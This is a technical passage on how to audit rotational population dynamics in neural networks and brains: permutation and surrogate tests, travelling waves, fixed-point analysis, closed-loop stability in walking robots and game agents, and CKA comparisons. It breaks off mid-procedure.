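In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated 200 neurons tuned to the velocity of reaches in 13 directions. Each neuron's activity led or lagged the movement by its own fixed delay, and the delays had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to the spread in earlier recordings. The population's activity rotated, whereas the simulated neurons in the 2012 study, which had no such delays, barely rotated. The ratio of the skew-symmetric fit to the unconstrained fit was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 that Michaels and colleagues calculated for recorded neurons, so that ratio can't be used to distinguish a tuning model from motor cortex.

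Their covariance-matched permutation test works as follows:

1. For each neuron separately, reassign its traces to conditions at random. The trace from a leftward reach might now carry the label of an upward one.
2. Swap pairs of conditions within single neurons, keeping a swap only if it brings the covariances between neurons closer to the original ones. Stop when the similarity passes 95%, which usually takes thousands of swaps.
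3. Run jPCA on the result and record the ratio of the two fits.
4. Repeat 100 to 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of permuted data sets with a higher ratio than the real data.

Permutation preserves the shape of every trace, and so each neuron's delay. The neurons also covary about as much as before. Permutation disrupts only how conditions line up across neurons. The dynamical account requires this alignment, because in that account each condition's starting state sets the phase and size of the oscillation for the whole population.

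Permutation weakened the rotations in the recordings and in a recurrent network that Michaels and colleagues had trained to produce the reaches (both p < 0.001), but not in the tuning model (p = 0.71). Without step 2, permutation destroyed the rotations in the tuning model as well, so an auditor who used a plain shuffle would have mistaken delayed tuning for dynamics.

Lebedev and colleagues reply that some permutations may make the data ill-conditioned, so that jPCA finds no rotations even though the sequence is intact. They also object to judging the simulations by jPCA. The first objection fits the plain shuffle well. It is weaker against the matched version, because matching restored the rotations in the tuning model, so jPCA can still find rotations in permuted data. It might still have missed them in the permuted recordings. An auditor can test for this by adding a known sequence to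 the policy's activity, permuting it in the same way, and checking whether the analysis still detects it.

Michaels and colleagues also give a reason not to treat a good fit to a delayed-tuning model as evidence for tuning. A velocity-tuning model fitted to their recurrent network explained 63% of the variance on average and assigned the units a wide range of delays, even though the network had no fixed delays and its units' preferred directions changed quickly during movement.

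Their test can miss real dynamics if the oscillations have the same phase in every condition. This is a serious limitation for walking robots, because aligning each stride to the moment when one foot leaves the ground gives every condition nearly the same phase, so a failed test is little evidence against real dynamics. In subsets of the recordings, the test also generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions to reach significance, so the seven walking speeds that Rush and colleagues used would probably be too few.

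*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* instead arranges the data by neuron, condition and time, and measures whether the data are simpler to describe across neurons or across conditions. If neurons reflect external variables, each neuron's activity is a mixture of a few signals that all the neurons share. In a linear dynamical system, each condition is a mixture of a few patterns across neurons and time, one for each dimension of the starting state. All the visual cortex data sets were simpler across neurons, and all the motor cortex data sets were simpler across conditions.

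However, this comparison can't exclude a tuned sequence. In the model that Michaels and colleagues simulated, the height of each bump is a mixture of a constant and the sine and cosine of the reach direction. Three patterns therefore describe every condition, while the varied delays make the model complicated across neurons, so it would look dynamical by this measure.

### Surrogates that keep smoothness and correlation

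Smooth, correlated activity can also rotate by chance, and ordinary shuffles are a poor check for this. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points preserves the number of dimensions but destroys smoothness, while shuffling conditions does the opposite. Real data can then rotate more strongly than the shuffled data simply because they are smoother or have fewer dimensions.

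Elsayed and Cunningham's tensor maximum entropy method, from 2017, generates surrogate data that keep both properties. Surrogate data are artificial data that preserve simple statistics of a recording and lack the structure under test. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* sets out the calculation:

1. Arrange the activity in a three-way table Z, with entries for each time t, unit k and condition c.
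2. Subtract average values until the mean at each time, the mean of each unit and the mean of each condition are all zero. Store what was subtracted.
3. Calculate three covariance matrices, one across times, one across units and one across conditions. The entry for times i and j, for example, is the sum of Z(i,k,c) · Z(j,k,c) over all units and conditions.
4. Find the probability distribution that matches those means and covariances on average and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy.
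5. Draw many data sets from that distribution and run the complete analysis on each.

For 50 time steps, 128 units and ten conditions, the table has 64,000 entries, and the three matrices hold fewer than 9,600 distinct numbers. The surrogates roughly match the original in smoothness, number of dimensions and similarity between conditions. The method randomises any further coordination between times, units and conditions.

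The auditor then compares the real rotation score with the surrogate scores. If 4 of 1,000 surrogates score at least as high, p is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. The auditor can also match the covariances in stages, first across times only, then across times and units, then across times, units and conditions. If the real score is higher than those of the surrogates matched only across times, but not those of the surrogates matched across all three, correlations between units or conditions are enough to explain it.

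*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used these surrogates to test whether rotations during speech were stronger than expected from the smoothness of the recordings across time, neurons and words. A low p-value in this test does not rule out a sequence, because the surrogates contain no consistent sequence. The method stores correlations across units and across times separately, so averaged over many surrogates, unit A leads unit B as often and as strongly as B leads A. A population whose units peak in a fixed order lacks that symmetry, so it can show stronger rotations than the surrogates even if no rule links one state to the next.

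Whether rotations are significant also depends on the number of signals analyzed. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, neural rotations that were significant against 1,000 surrogates lost significance when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result for a robot's 12 torques therefore doesn't show that the torques lack rotations. A fairer comparison would be with the same analysis run on repeated random draws of 12 units from the network.

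*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* trained a recurrent network of 512 units by reinforcement learning to control an arm with artificial muscles. During reaches, rotations fitted the recurrent layer's activity better than they fitted tensor maximum entropy surrogates. The input layer and the muscle commands showed no such rotations, and networks without recurrence showed weaker and less coherent ones. Smoothness and correlation alone are therefore a poor explanation for the recurrent layer's rotations, but units peaking in a fixed sequence could still produce them. The comparison with the muscle commands is also uneven, because it sets 512 signals beside at most 12. The networks without recurrence controlled the arm less well, so their weaker rotations could reflect poorer movement.

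### Travelling waves and phantom oscillations

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the sequence account to 59 recordings from five data sets. When they sorted the neurons by peak time, all the data sets showed a travelling wave, meaning that activity passed along the sorted list, though the neurons need not be neighbours in the brain. They showed mathematically that such a wave is sufficient but not necessary for rotation within one condition. For several conditions to rotate together, the wave must also keep a similar form across them. In recordings of grasping, where the neurons' activity varied more between conditions, the shared rotation was weak or absent.

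The gyration number allows data sets to be compared without jPCA. It is computed from the matrix ẊXᵀ, whose entry for units i and j sums, over all times and conditions, the rate of change of unit i multiplied by the activity of unit j. A skew-symmetric matrix again means pure rotation. The gyration number is the size of the imaginary parts of the leading pair of complex eigenvalues, divided by the total size of all the eigenvalues. A similar score from the real parts measures growth or decay. Because the calculation uses every unit, it needs no principal component analysis. An auditor can use it as a second measure in a permutation test when the jPCA result is in doubt.

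The evidence for waves also has weak points. Kuzmina and colleagues fitted a bump to each neuron in each condition separately, so a good fit shows that the traces resemble bumps, but not that the neurons peak in a fixed order. Their sorted plots also hide neurons with several peaks. Sorting by peak time produces a diagonal band even from pure noise, since every trace has a maximum somewhere. A simple safeguard is to sort the units by peak time on half of the trials and plot the other half in that order, because only a repeatable sequence will still form a band.

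Preprocessing can also change the result. In recordings from somatosensory cortex during grasping, Kuzmina and colleagues found that widening the smoothing filter from 10 to 20 milliseconds could determine whether rotations appeared. An auditor of an artificial policy can usually avoid this problem, because continuous unit activity doesn't need the smoothing that spikes need.

Principal component analysis can also produce oscillations that are not present in any unit. Shinn (2023) demonstrated these "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss them in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. When signals are smooth, or are shifted copies of one another, their principal components resemble the sine waves of a Fourier series, so very different data sets can give similar components.

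A short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how this happens with shifted signals. Suppose every neuron carries the same bump z(t), with its own strength a and a small time shift τ. Its activity is approximately

a · z(t + τ) ≈ a · z(t) + aτ · z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of the bump. With no shifts, one dimension describes the whole population. With shifts, a second component appears that follows z′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. Plotting z′ against z gives a loop, although every neuron only rose and fell once.

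In brain recordings, such shifts can arise when experimenters combine neurons from different sessions. Logging all of a policy's units at once removes that cause, but trials may still start at slightly different times. Williams's *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data* reports that small shifts from trial to trial also create illusory dimensions. A rotation in the first few components is therefore worth checking in single trials and in the activity of individual units.

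### What the sequence itself can reveal

A repeatable sequence is useful to an auditor even if it fully explains a rotation. If units peak in a fixed order, the auditor can tell from the pattern of activity how far a movement has progressed, and later layers can combine the peaks to produce almost any smooth output.

That flexibility also limits what a successful readout can prove. Lebedev and colleagues used linear regression to map the reaching data onto a circle and onto a figure of eight. Both fits, made on half of the conditions, carried over to the other half. They did so because the shared sequence reliably indicates the time within each trial, and regression can turn that timing signal into either shape. Success on new data therefore shows that the timing signal is real, but it is not evidence that the network computes the particular shape the auditor chose.

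More informative tests involve a prediction about behaviour. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* gives an example using rotational component analysis, which finds the plane where the average of j, the measure of turning, is largest relative to its variation. In macaque recordings, the average accumulated turning in this plane was 0.89 times its standard deviation across trials, compared with 0.05 in the plane that jPCA found from the same unaveraged data.

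The study used recordings from 25 mice trained to pull a lever after a tone. The analysis found the plane from activity at rest, without using information about the task. The tone came at a random moment, and the position of the mouse's activity in the plane when it sounded helped predict whether the mouse would pull the lever. This relationship was three times as steep as in the plane of the two leading principal components, and close to the steepest among 2,000 random planes. On held-out sessions, position in the plane predicted the outcome better than pupil size, a common indicator of arousal, although the plane contained only 0.6% of the variance. The results show that phase carries information about behaviour, but not that changing the phase would change behaviour.

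An auditor could adapt this design to a walking robot by fitting the plane during ordinary walking and then changing the commanded direction at random moments. The auditor would test whether the phase when the command changes predicts how many milliseconds pass before the robot turns, and would again compare the result with readouts from posture alone and from an untrained copy of the network.

The auditor can also test whether a sequence tracks elapsed time or progress through the movement. Suppose a unit peaks 150 milliseconds into a 600-millisecond stride. In a 400-millisecond stride, it should peak at 150 milliseconds if it tracks time, but at 100 if it tracks progress. The auditor should choose the units, sort them and fit the readout on one set of trials, then predict the peaks on another set with different stride durations. Those trials should not be stretched to a common duration,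 because aligning them to the footfall that the readout is supposed to predict would build the footfall's timing into the data.

### Choosing the comparison

The auditor can start with the easiest check, plotting the units in sorted order on held-out trials. The auditor should also run the whole analysis on an artificial fixed sequence and an artificial rotation, each with as many units and conditions as the real data. If the analysis can't distinguish the two, its result for the policy is weak evidence either way. Which other comparisons to run depends on the specific doubt about the rotation.

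| Doubt about the rotation | Comparison | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting created the order of the peaks | Sort on half of the trials and plot the other half | An order that exists only in the trials used for sorting |
| Smooth, correlated activity rotates by chance | Tensor maximum entropy surrogates | Smoothness, number of dimensions and similarity between conditions as a sufficient explanation |
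| Each unit has a fixed delay, and conditions change only the height of its activity | Covariance-matched permutations | Fixed delays and overall covariance as a sufficient explanation |
| The same loop would appear without training | The recorded observations fed to an untrained copy | The architecture and inputs as a sufficient explanation |

A rotation that passes all of these checks depends on how activity is coordinated across units and conditions, and training has shaped it. The network may still be following a rhythm in its sensory input, since every comparison in the table uses activity recorded while that input was present. The agent's actions also may not depend on the rotation.

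## Finding out whether the network or its loop with the body produces the dynamics

Suppose a limb swings like a pendulum, once per second, and two units report on it. The activity of one unit is the limb's angle. The activity of the other is the limb's velocity divided by ω, where ω is 6.28 radians per second, the rate of the swing. The units have no memory and no connection to each other. If the angle follows cos(ωt), then

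x₁ = cos(ωt) and x₂ = −sin(ωt)

and the population state traces a perfect circle, clockwise. The activities also satisfy dx₁/dt = ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = −ωx₁, which is the linear rule that jPCA fits, with a skew-symmetric matrix. jPCA would report one turn per second and explain all of the change. Tangling would be low too, because the state never passes the same point in two directions.

Recording opposite movements wouldn't expose these units. If the limb starts on the other side, both activities change sign, and the state still turns clockwise, but from the opposite side of the circle. A plot of a joint's velocity against its angle turns the same way for every swing, because a positive velocity always increases the angle. Churchland and colleagues argued in 2012 that a copy of the hand's path would turn in opposite directions for clockwise and anticlockwise reaches, which is true of a plot of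 positions but not of velocity against angle.

Holding the input constant exposes units that only relay the angle and velocity they receive. Their activity stops changing, so the circular trajectory stops at once. A network that generates its own rotation would keep rotating, or spiral to rest if the rotation is damped.

An auditor of an artificial policy can run this test without the simulator by feeding the network the same observation at every step. Several observations from different moments of the stride, and several commands, are worth trying because a network may produce a rhythm under some inputs but not others. The auditor can also replay a recorded stream of observations 10% slower. If the rotation also slows by 10%, the input is setting its speed. This is weaker evidence than the constant-observation test gives, because a network with its own rhythm can lock onto an input of a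 similar frequency.

### Arms with and without recurrent connections

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues looked for this problem in networks that controlled a simulated two-joint, six-muscle arm. Each network had two layers of 500 units, with recurrent connections within each layer. It received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activities after a 50-millisecond delay. In the posture task, a load pushed the hand about 3 centimetres off target, and the network had to bring it back with sensory feedback as its only input. In the reaching task, the network also received the target and a go cue.

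They then trained networks without recurrent connections on the same tasks. These networks also controlled the arm well, though their times to reach a target varied more. The table shows how well jPCA's rotation-only matrix S and the unconstrained matrix M fit the output layer's activity.

| Task | Recurrent connections | Fastest rotation, turns per second | Fit of S | Fit of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
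| Posture | Yes | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Posture | No | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Reaching | Yes | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Reaching | No | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In all four cases, S fitted better than it did for surrogate data. Rotation is therefore poor evidence of recurrent connections, although the rotations were slower and weaker without them.

The arm probably produces the remaining rotation. In the posture task, the joint angles and velocities rotated at 1.1 turns per second, while the muscle activities hardly rotated. A linear readout from the sensory feedback reproduced the output layer's activity, even in the recurrent networks (R² = 0.99). This fit doesn't establish that the feedback drives the output layer, because the network's commands also shape the feedback.

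A more direct comparison multiplies each connection's weight by the activity that passes through it. In the input layer, the recurrent weights were slightly larger than the sensory ones, but the sensory signals contributed about twice as much to the units' input. Comparing only the weights would have wrongly ranked the recurrent signals as the larger source.

Memory can also remain in a network after someone removes its recurrent connections. The published reviews of the paper point out that each unit in the original version still kept part of its previous activity:

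h(t+1) = (1 − a)h(t) + a · tanh(input)

With a = 0.5, half of the old activity carries over at each step. Kalidindi and colleagues removed the carry-over term, reran the simulations and found nearly identical activity. A filter that smooths a robot's actions can preserve memory in a similar way.

The rotations depended on the movement. When the network followed a target moving at constant speed, the arm's velocity stayed nearly constant while its angle kept changing, so the two no longer traced a loop. The fit of S fell to 0.13, and the fastest rotation fell to 0.18 turns per second. Even this weak rotation was significant against surrogates, so a low p-value is little evidence that a rotation is strong. An auditor could have a robot arm follow a slow, steady target and check whether its network's activity still rotates.

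Kalidindi and colleagues found the same ambiguity in monkeys that resisted a push to the arm. The fit of S was 0.41 for 553 neurons from motor cortex and 0.49 for 219 neurons from somatosensory and parietal cortex. The monkeys' joint movements also showed rotational dynamics, at about 1.4 turns per second, but their muscle activity did not. Rotation therefore appears both in motor cortex, which commands movement, and in areas that mainly receive information about it.

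Feedback from the moving limb cannot explain the activity that precedes movement, and Kalidindi and colleagues say their model doesn't capture this activity. Internal connections or input from other parts of the brain could produce it.

### Evidence for outside input and for internal constraints

If motor cortex runs by itself during a movement, two movements that start from the same state must follow the same path. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* with two people who had lost the use of their hands and steered a cursor through electrodes in motor cortex. Lowering the cursor's sensitivity lengthened one participant's average movement from 0.43 to 1.91 seconds, and the other's from 0.79 to 2.07 seconds.

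Short and long movements in the same direction started from similar neural states. The state changed quickly at first, but its speed then dropped by about 92% and stayed near its resting level while the cursor kept moving. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference between short and long movements to input from outside motor cortex, but differences among neurons they did not record could also contribute. An auditor can remove that doubt by copying a policy's complete state and running the policy from that state with two different streams of observations. If the policy has no randomness of its own, any difference between the runs must come from the observations.

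Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) make a broader case for input in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*. They built networks that combine the firing rates of recorded neurons with artificial connections. These networks reproduced the individual neurons' activity and the population's sudden changes of state during a reach. In the models, input from neurons that were active in brief episodes caused those changes, not internal connections. The result makes continuous input a plausible driver of the dynamics, but other mixtures of input and internal connections might reproduce the same firing rates.

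Removing an input gives stronger evidence than modelling it. Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026) cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb in mice and left the motor nerves intact (*Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex during voluntary limb movement*). The mice could still reach, but their peak speed was 28.5 centimetres per second, compared with 42.4 in intact mice, and their reaches lasted almost twice as long. The voltage of motor cortex neurons began to change about 450 milliseconds before movement in intact mice, but only 150 milliseconds before movement in mice with cut nerves. The broad shift in cortical activity between rest and movement remained after the cut, so Voigt, Rau and colleagues conclude that the brain generates that shift internally and that feedback shapes much of the other activity.

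The best recent evidence for internal constraints comes from monkeys that tried to change their own neural activity. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes how experimenters showed the animals their motor cortex activity as a moving cursor and challenged them to alter the natural sequences of that activity. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one challenge was to run a sequence backwards. The monkeys could not do it, even with practice, visual feedback and a reward. This is hard to explain if motor cortex simply follows whatever input the animal chooses to send, but the constraint could lie in a wider circuit that includes the areas sending the input.

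A rhythm can also come from elsewhere in the same nervous system. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* found that motor cortex in walking mice carries the state of a rhythm that the spinal cord generates. Likewise, one layer of a policy can pass on a rhythm from another. To test whether a layer generates the rhythm itself, the auditor needs to hold that layer's inputs constant, because other layers can still drive it if only the robot's sensor readings are held constant.

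### Finding the network's resting states

Running a network with constant input shows what it does from one starting state. Fixed-point analysis, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak described for recurrent networks in 2013, examines many states at once. A fixed point is a state in which the network would stay as long as its input didn't change. The analysis works as follows:

1. Choose a constant input o*.
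2. For any state h, calculate q(h) = ½|f(h, o*) − h|², where f is the network's update rule. This is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state drifts slowly.
3. Start from many states, including some recorded during behaviour, and adjust each one by gradient descent to make q as small as possible. The network's weights stay the same.
4. Keep the states where q is almost zero and merge duplicates.
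5. At each remaining state, calculate the Jacobian J. Its entry for units i and j is the change in unit i's next activity per small change in unit j's present activity. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes approximately Jd one step later.
6. Find the eigenvalues of J.

Deviations in an eigenvalue's direction shrink if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grow if it is larger. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. If some are larger and some smaller, it is a saddle point, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. The boundary is 1 here, rather than zero as in jPCA, because J gives the next state rather than the rate of change.

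A complex pair of eigenvalues means the state rotates around the fixed point. For example, a network that runs at 50 steps per second might have the pair 0.95 ± 0.25i. Their magnitude is √(0.95² + 0.25²) = 0.98, and their angle is 0.257 radians per step. The state therefore turns about twice a second and keeps 65% of its deviation after each turn. On its own, this network would oscillate for a while and then settle.

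A single unit with the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o) shows why the choice of input o matters. With o = 0, it has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The Jacobian is 2 at the middle point and 0.17 at the outer ones, so the middle point repels, the outer ones attract, and the unit can store either of two values. With o = 1, the only fixed point is at about 0.995, and the unit converges to it whichever value it held. An auditor who tested only o = 1 would miss the memory.

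The method finds fixed points but does not directly find rhythms. A self-sustaining rhythm often circles a fixed point that has complex eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1. When the analysis finds such a point, the auditor can start the network near it, hold the input constant, and see whether the state spirals out into a lasting loop. This test is needed because the eigenvalues describe only small deviations from the fixed point.

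### Fixed points in two walking robots

*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) used fixed points to compare two recurrent controllers for the simulated ANYmal. The controllers had the same architecture, but training traced errors back through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) in one and 4 (80 milliseconds) in the other. Both experienced random pushes during training. In tests with sideways pushes, the 16-step controller reliably withstood forces of about 3 times the robot's weight in one direction and 3.5 times in the other, while the 4-step controller withstood about 1.5 and 2.5 times.

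Rush and colleagues set all sensory input to zero and searched for fixed points in the recurrent layer's full state of 256 numbers, which includes both parts of the LSTM's memory. The robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and, between them, a saddle point with one unstable direction. The fragile controller had seven: two attractors, four saddle points and one on the border of stability. Its attractors also lay farther from the middle of the loop its activity traced during walking than the robust controller's did.

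When given zero sensory input and a command to stand, the robust robots stood still, while the fragile ones kept stepping in place. Rush and colleagues interpret the stepping as poorer balance and connect it to the more complicated arrangement of fixed points. This finding is more useful to an auditor than a plot of a rotation because it links a property of the network to the robot's visible behaviour.

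The evidence for the link still comes from only one controller of each kind, and the two differ in more than their fixed points. An auditor could train a dozen controllers with each setting and check whether the number of saddle points predicts stepping among controllers trained in the same way. Zero input is also an unusual condition. A standing robot's joint angles need not be zero, and the ordinary layers before the recurrent layer still send it a constant signal when their own input is zero.

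The analysis also bears on where the walking rhythm comes from. When Rush and colleagues started the robust controller near its fixed points with zero input, its state spiralled into one of the two attractors. It had no lasting rhythm in that condition, although its activity loops steadily when the robot walks. Input during walking may sustain the rhythm. To find out, the auditor would need to repeat the analysis with the observations and commands of a walking robot, since a constant command to walk might start a rhythm that does not arise with zero input.

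### Why the network and body form one system

Sometimes neither part has a rhythm of its own. Imagine a sled on a frictionless rail. One push sends it gliding away at constant speed, and it never returns. Now add a network without memory that reads the sled's position p and applies a force of −39.5p per kilogram. The position then follows

d²p/dt² = −39.5p

and the sled swings back and forth once per second. Without the network, the sled glides. With constant input, the network applies a constant force. The rhythm exists only while the two are connected, so there is no answer to the question of which part generates it.

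A reviewer of Kalidindi and colleagues' paper made the same point about the simulated arm. In the equation dx/dt = Ax + u, x is the network's activity, A stands for its recurrent connections and u for its input. Setting A to zero removes the network's internal loop, but if u depends on x through the movement of the arm, past activity still affects future activity.

To analyse both loops, the auditor joins the network's state h and the state s of the body and surroundings into one state (h, s). The Jacobian then has four blocks:

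J = [[∂h′/∂h, ∂h′/∂s], [∂s′/∂h, ∂s′/∂s]]

Here h′ and s′ are the states one step later. Ordinary fixed-point analysis uses only the top-left block, which describes the network with constant input. The top-right block describes the body's effect on the network, and the bottom-left block the network's effect on the body. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix can differ completely from those of either diagonal block. In a simulator, the auditor can estimate the matrix by slightly changing each number in the joint state and running one step.

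Walking complicates this because a foot striking the ground changes the forces abruptly. Comparing the joint state of network and body at successive footfalls of the same leg is often easier. A steady gait is then a fixed point of the map from one stride to the next. If all eigenvalues of the map linearized at that point have magnitude below 1, the gait recovers from small disturbances and is a stable limit cycle of the whole loop.

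The auditor can also change the delay around the loop. Kalidindi and colleagues trained separate reaching networks with feedback delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds. As the delay increased, rotation slowed from 1.90 to 1.60 and then 1.47 turns per second in networks with recurrent connections, and from 1.52 to 1.45 and then 1.12 in networks without them. Because they trained different networks for each delay, training may account for part of the change. Adding a few milliseconds of delay to a trained policy would avoid that problem, though too much could make the robot fall.

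A physical robot can't return to exactly the same joint state, so its auditor may have to rely on natural variation. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* studies how each trial departs from the average path for its condition. In recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, these departures revealed recurrent dynamics that changed over time but were always stable. For a robot, the auditor would check whether small departures rotate at the same rate as the average path. If they only fade while the average path rotates, the input probably drives the rotation. The measurement should cover an interval shorter than the feedback delay, or the departures will also pass through the body.

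### Closed loops in mazes and games

Li and colleagues applied the joint view to recurrent policies that play games. Some of their agents searched for a goal in mazes on a 10-by-10 grid and saw only the 3-by-3 area around them. Others played video games from raw images. The networks included classic recurrent designs and the newer Mamba. Li and colleagues trained them either by following the gradient of the reward or by trying random changes to the weights and favouring those that scored well.

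Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times. After each attempt, the environment put the agent back at the start, but the network kept its memory. Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that repeated with every attempt. The loops closed in the full state space as well as in a two-dimensional plot, with the state returning to within about 0.00001 of where it had been one attempt earlier.

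To measure stability, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed at first by a tiny disturbance. At each step they measured the separation δ between the two joint states, and then averaged the logarithm of its growth from one step to the next. Over K steps this is approximately

λ = (1/K) ln(δ_end / δ_start)

If the separation shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 in 100 steps, λ is −0.046 per step. The two runs converge when λ is negative and diverge when it is positive. Over runs of 1,000 steps, λ was negative for the trained policies and positive for untrained networks. An auditor who repeats this should stop measuring before the separation reaches the limit of the computer's precision, because after that the ratio is only rounding error.

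A negative λ doesn't show that the state follows a loop, since two runs that settle at the same fixed point also converge. It doesn't show that the network generates its own timing either. When a rhythm sustains itself without outside timing, a nudge forward along the loop leaves it permanently ahead, so the separation in that direction neither grows nor shrinks. Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state while leaving the observations unchanged, and in most of their tasks the state soon returned to step with the original loop, as a rhythm does when something outside sets its timing.

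Their explanation is that the restarts set the period. Each restart sends the agent along the same route, so the same observations arrive in the same order. Suppose that, for any observation, the network multiplies the distance between two nearby states by 0.9 at each step. If an attempt lasts 20 steps, the distance falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12% of its initial value, by the end of the first attempt, and to less than 0.2% after three. All states in that region therefore converge on a single loop with the same period as the observations.

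A stable loop found by restarting the network may break once the environment is reconnected. Li and colleagues replayed one sequence of observations to a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states. Most runs settled into stable loops, but most of those loops produced different actions from the ones that had led to the observations. They call these mismatched loops ghost orbits. With the environment reconnected, the wrong actions would bring new observations and break the loop. Only a few groups of loops produced the right actions, and the same search found none in untrained networks.

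The auditor can check any result from replayed input by comparing the network's actions, after it has settled, with the recorded ones. If they differ, the settled activity could not continue in the real environment, however stable it looks.

A rhythm set by the environment can still carry information the agent has learned. Li and colleagues found that similar routes through a maze corresponded to loops in neighbouring parts of the network's hidden space. The match between routes and loops remained strong across ten dimensions, but it fell sharply after three in a randomised network made to produce the same actions. An auditor who finds that the input drives a loop should therefore also check what the loop's position in the hidden space encodes.

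Recovery was slower in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games where moving opponents or prey keep changing what the agent sees. Li and colleagues studied only tasks with restarts. A walking robot has no restarts, although regular footfalls might play a similar role. Results from mazes do not show that a robot's network would settle into a loop, so its stability needs a separate test.

### Policies with no recurrent state

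A policy without a recurrent layer can be at least as good at control as one that has it. When none of the controllers had experienced pushes during training, Rush and colleagues' feedforward network withstood them better than either recurrent network. But lacking a recurrent layer changes what an auditor can conclude from activity over time. The table shows what happens when the auditor holds the sensory input constant and the policy has no randomness of its own.

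| What the policy receives or produces | What carries over | Result of constant sensory input |
|---|---|---|
| One observation at a time | Nothing | Activity stops changing at once |
| A stack of n recent observations | The last n observations | Activity stops changing once the stack is full of copies |
| Its own last action as an input | The last action | Activity can keep changing, because each action affects the next |
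| A clock signal | The clock's phase | Activity repeats at the clock's rate |
| Several future actions at once | The actions not yet carried out | Each new group of actions is the same as the last |

For the first two kinds of network, a rotation during walking must involve the body or something else that changes the observations. Low tangling cannot show that the network generates its own pattern, and fixed-point analysis has no internal resting state to find. These networks also can't hold a prepared state that starts a movement and then evolves on its own. They may still contain a signal for elapsed time, but they have to calculate it from their current input. If that input is a stack of ten observations at 50 per second, the network can't use anything that left no trace in the last fifth of a second.

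The third kind, a feedforward network that receives its own last action, is easy to misclassify because its loop lies outside its layers. The auditor should run it both with that input held constant and with it free to change. Freezing a clock signal along with the sensors would also stop a rhythm that the clock was producing.

The auditor can still read variables from the layers, compare tasks with matched movements, change unit activity and measure what the robot does. The joint analysis also works, with the body's state and any stored observations or actions in place of h. A feedforward policy can therefore be part of a stable limit cycle, as the memoryless network was with the sled.

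For transformers that output several actions at once, the answer depends on the timescale. Such a network might read the camera images and an instruction, then produce 25 actions that the robot carries out over half a second. New observations don't affect the planned actions during that time, so the network has produced the pattern in advance, and the auditor can read it directly from the output. Over longer periods, each group of actions depends on new observations, so the movement again depends on the loop with the body.

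The activity inside such a network has several orderings that resemble time. It passes from layer to layer, and some designs refine the whole group of actions over repeated passes, but neither ordering corresponds to the progress of the movement. The positions of the 25 actions do correspond to future moments. However, designers often mark these positions with sine and cosine waves, which can produce rotations in the activity before any training. Rotations produced this way would also appear in an untrained copy of the network.

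The schedule can also add a rhythm. If the robot looks again every half second, the network's activity may change twice a second for that reason alone. An auditor can have the robot carry out only the first 15 of the 25 actions before looking again, which shortens the interval to 0.3 seconds. A rhythm caused by the schedule should then speed up to about 3.3 cycles per second, while one tied to the swing of the limb should stay close to its old rate.

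## Separating the plan for a task from the control of movement

An agent may run along a corridor in one task and towards an orb in another, moving its legs in much the same way. The network that controls it could separate two kinds of activity. A task-specific plan depends on the task and selects or directs the movements. Task-invariant kinematic control produces a given movement in the same way whatever the task. If a policy has this division, an auditor should be able to redirect the agent by changing the plan, without disrupting its gait.

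In 2019, Merel and colleagues first claimed that a trained controller separates the plan for a task from the control of movement. They studied a simulated rat with four unlabelled tasks and supported the claim by measuring behaviour, comparing layers, running jPCA, and silencing or stimulating units.

### Behaviour and activity at different timescales

Merel and colleagues reduced the rat's posture to 15 principal components of the joint angles and 15 of the joint positions. They then measured how strongly each component oscillated at each frequency around each moment. A map of the resulting features grouped the behaviour into recognisable movements such as rearing, jumping, running, climbing and spinning.

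Joint speeds, forces and other fast-changing features covered similar ranges in all four tasks. Slow patterns of movement, at 0.3 to 5 cycles per second, differed more between tasks. The rat seems to have reused the same quick movements and combined them differently in each task.

Core units also fluctuated more slowly than units in the policy layers, typically over 1 to 10 seconds rather than less than a second.

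### Comparing layers with centred kernel alignment

To find out what each layer carried, Merel and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). It scores how far two sets of measurements agree about which behaviours resemble each other:

1. Sort all the time points into 50 clusters of similar behaviour.
2. Average each unit's activity within each cluster. This gives a table X with one row per cluster and one column per unit. Subtract each column's mean.
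3. Calculate K = XXᵀ. Its entry for two clusters is large and positive if the layer responds to both in a similar way.
4. Do the same for another layer, or for a set of body measurements, to get a second matrix L.
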